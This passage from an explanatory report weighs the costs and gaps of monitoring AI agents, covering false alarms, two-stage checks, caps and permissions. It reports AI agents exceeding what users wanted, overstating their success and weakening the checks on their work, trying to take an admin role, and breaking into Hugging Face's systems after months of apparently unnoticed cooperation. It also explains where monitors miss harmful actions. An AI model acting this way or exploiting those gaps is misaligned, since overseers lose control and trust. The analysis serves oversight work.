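OpenAI's actual monitoring falls between these cases. In August, the company estimated that monitoring took about 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely by kind of work. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing. These investigators examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

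The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the 20% figure applies to internal research and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so monitoring's share of that total is unknown. Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for auto mode's checks, which it says use a small number of extra tokens per action.

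Monitoring can cost much less if a light check chooses what a more expensive one reads. Tech Policy Press' *We can't monitor AI agents at scale* gives the example of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Their computing cost fell from 23% to about 1% of that of the model they protect after Anthropic began running a light check on all traffic and the heavier analysis more selectively. Checking an agent's session may require more context than checking a conversation, so the saving could be smaller.

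### False alarms among 259 million actions

Paying people to read the alerts often costs more than the tokens used for monitoring. Suppose a firm runs 30,000 agents, as Anthropic did in August, and each takes an action every ten seconds around the clock. Together they take 259 million actions a day. At 2.1 cents each, the actions cost $5.4 million a day, and the small monitor described above adds $110,000.

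If the monitor raises a false alarm for 0.1% of actions, it produces 259,000 false alerts a day. Reading them at two minutes each takes 8,640 hours, or an eight-hour day for 1,080 people. At $60 an hour, that costs $518,000, almost five times as much as the monitor.

A second automated check can remove most of this work. Anthropic's auto mode first uses a fast filter that gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower check, which reasons before it answers, then runs only on the actions the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%.

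If a second check reduced the firm's false alarms by the same factor, about 12,200 a day would remain, enough work for 51 people. If the check used Opus 5.5, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 for each alert, it would cost 9 cents per alert. That comes to about $23,000 a day, and it would save $494,000 a day of people's time. But the check may reduce false alarms by a smaller factor when the monitor starts with so few, because the ones that are easy to dismiss are already gone.

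The second check also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two checks together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the two checks together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

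If one in a million actions at the large firm is harmful, that makes 259 harmful actions a day. The filter alone would miss 17 of them, and about one in 1,070 of its alerts would be real. Using both checks would miss 44, but one alert in 58 would be real. Despite missing more, using both checks may be safer if people lose concentration when nearly every alert is false, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment apparently did.

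Grouping alerts by task can also save time, but only if several alerts tend to come from the same task. That can happen because a monitor that wrongly flags a command will probably flag it again when the agent repeats it. The 259 million actions make up 8.6 million 30-step tasks. If false alarms were scattered among them at random, they would fall in about 255,000 different tasks, and grouping would save almost no time. The table is based on an assumed five alerts per affected task and three minutes to read them together.

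| Arrangement | Cases for people per day | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert separately | 259,000 | 1,080 |
| Alerts grouped by task | 52,000 | 324 |
| Second automated check | 12,200 | 51 |
| Both | 2,400 | 15 |

A monitor that blocks actions can often work without human input. When auto mode wrongly blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way, which adds about one step. If every action were checked and 0.4% were wrongly blocked, 11% of 30-step tasks would contain at least one wrong block. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, though some blocks were presumably justified.

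Real misconduct can also be common enough to keep reviewers busy. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 recorded coding sessions. In the public sessions, agents seriously overstated their success 1.8% of the time and seriously weakened the checking of their work 1.9% of the time. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and zero. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the large firm would have 8,600 serious cases a day, more than three times the number of false alarms in the last row of the table.

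### What the companies disclose

Nearly all the figures on monitoring come from the companies that run it, which choose what to publish and often define what counts as a success. The tests also have limits. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic assess monitoring of finished work with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. An outside firm, Apollo Research, similarly tested auto mode's monitor by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

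A monitor can't catch anything in activity it doesn't cover. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand, apparently without the staff's knowledge. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. In August it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools.

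Oversight is one of three things Anthropic measures about its own AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers the company's ability to oversee agents' actions on its systems and to intervene in them. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to other agents, which makes it harder for people to keep track. Anthropic also published its methods so that other laboratories can measure the same things.

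How much harm monitoring prevents depends on both the share of actions it covers and the share of harmful actions it catches among them. If a blocking monitor covers 95% of actions and stops 83% of the harmful ones it sees, 21% of harmful actions still go ahead, assuming they are equally common among the actions it doesn't cover. A later check of the records may find some of these, but a company would overstate prevention if it added the share of actions checked this way to the share the monitor covers.

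Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and follow these measurements. Until they do, the figures show what the company reports about itself. Old results may also stop applying as models change. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor, a prospect that experts had discussed in interviews for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

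### Caps, rate limits and narrow permissions

Some limits work without a human or machine judging each action. A spending cap stops an agent when its bill reaches a set amount, which is useful if the agent gets stuck in a loop. But the same cap allows more actions as prices fall. With a cap of $2, an agent can take about 95 actions at 2.1 cents each, or about 1,800 at 0.11 cents. A firm that wants to limit how much an agent does, as well as what it costs, has to lower the cap whenever prices fall or cap the number of actions instead.

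A rate limit restricts how often an agent can do something. Limiting every action would give up the speed the firm paid for, so it makes more sense to limit only the few kinds that can do harm. Suppose an agent may send ten emails an hour, and it takes an hour to notice a fault and stop the agent. About ten wrong emails go out, however fast the agent is. Without the limit, an agent that sends one email every second could send 3,600.

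Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked for an account that could only read billing data, and auto mode detected that the agent was trying to use a role with full administrative control. If the agent had been unable to grant that role, this check would not have been needed. Auto mode also suspends any rule that lets an agent run arbitrary programs, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code. OpenAI has similarly reduced the standing privileges in its research systems and isolated risky work from the internet.

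Somebody has to set these limits for each kind of work and change them when the work changes. A limit that is too tight stops useful actions along with harmful ones. An agent can also do damage with the permissions it needs, for instance by deleting the wrong file in a folder it is supposed to tidy, so monitors and people still have to look for such damage.

But the cost of setting permissions depends on how many kinds of work the agents do, and very little on how many actions they take. If someone paid $60 an hour spends an hour setting permissions for a task that agents then do 10,000 times, the cost is 0.6 cents per task. The small monitor, which adds a charge for every action, costs 1.3 cents.
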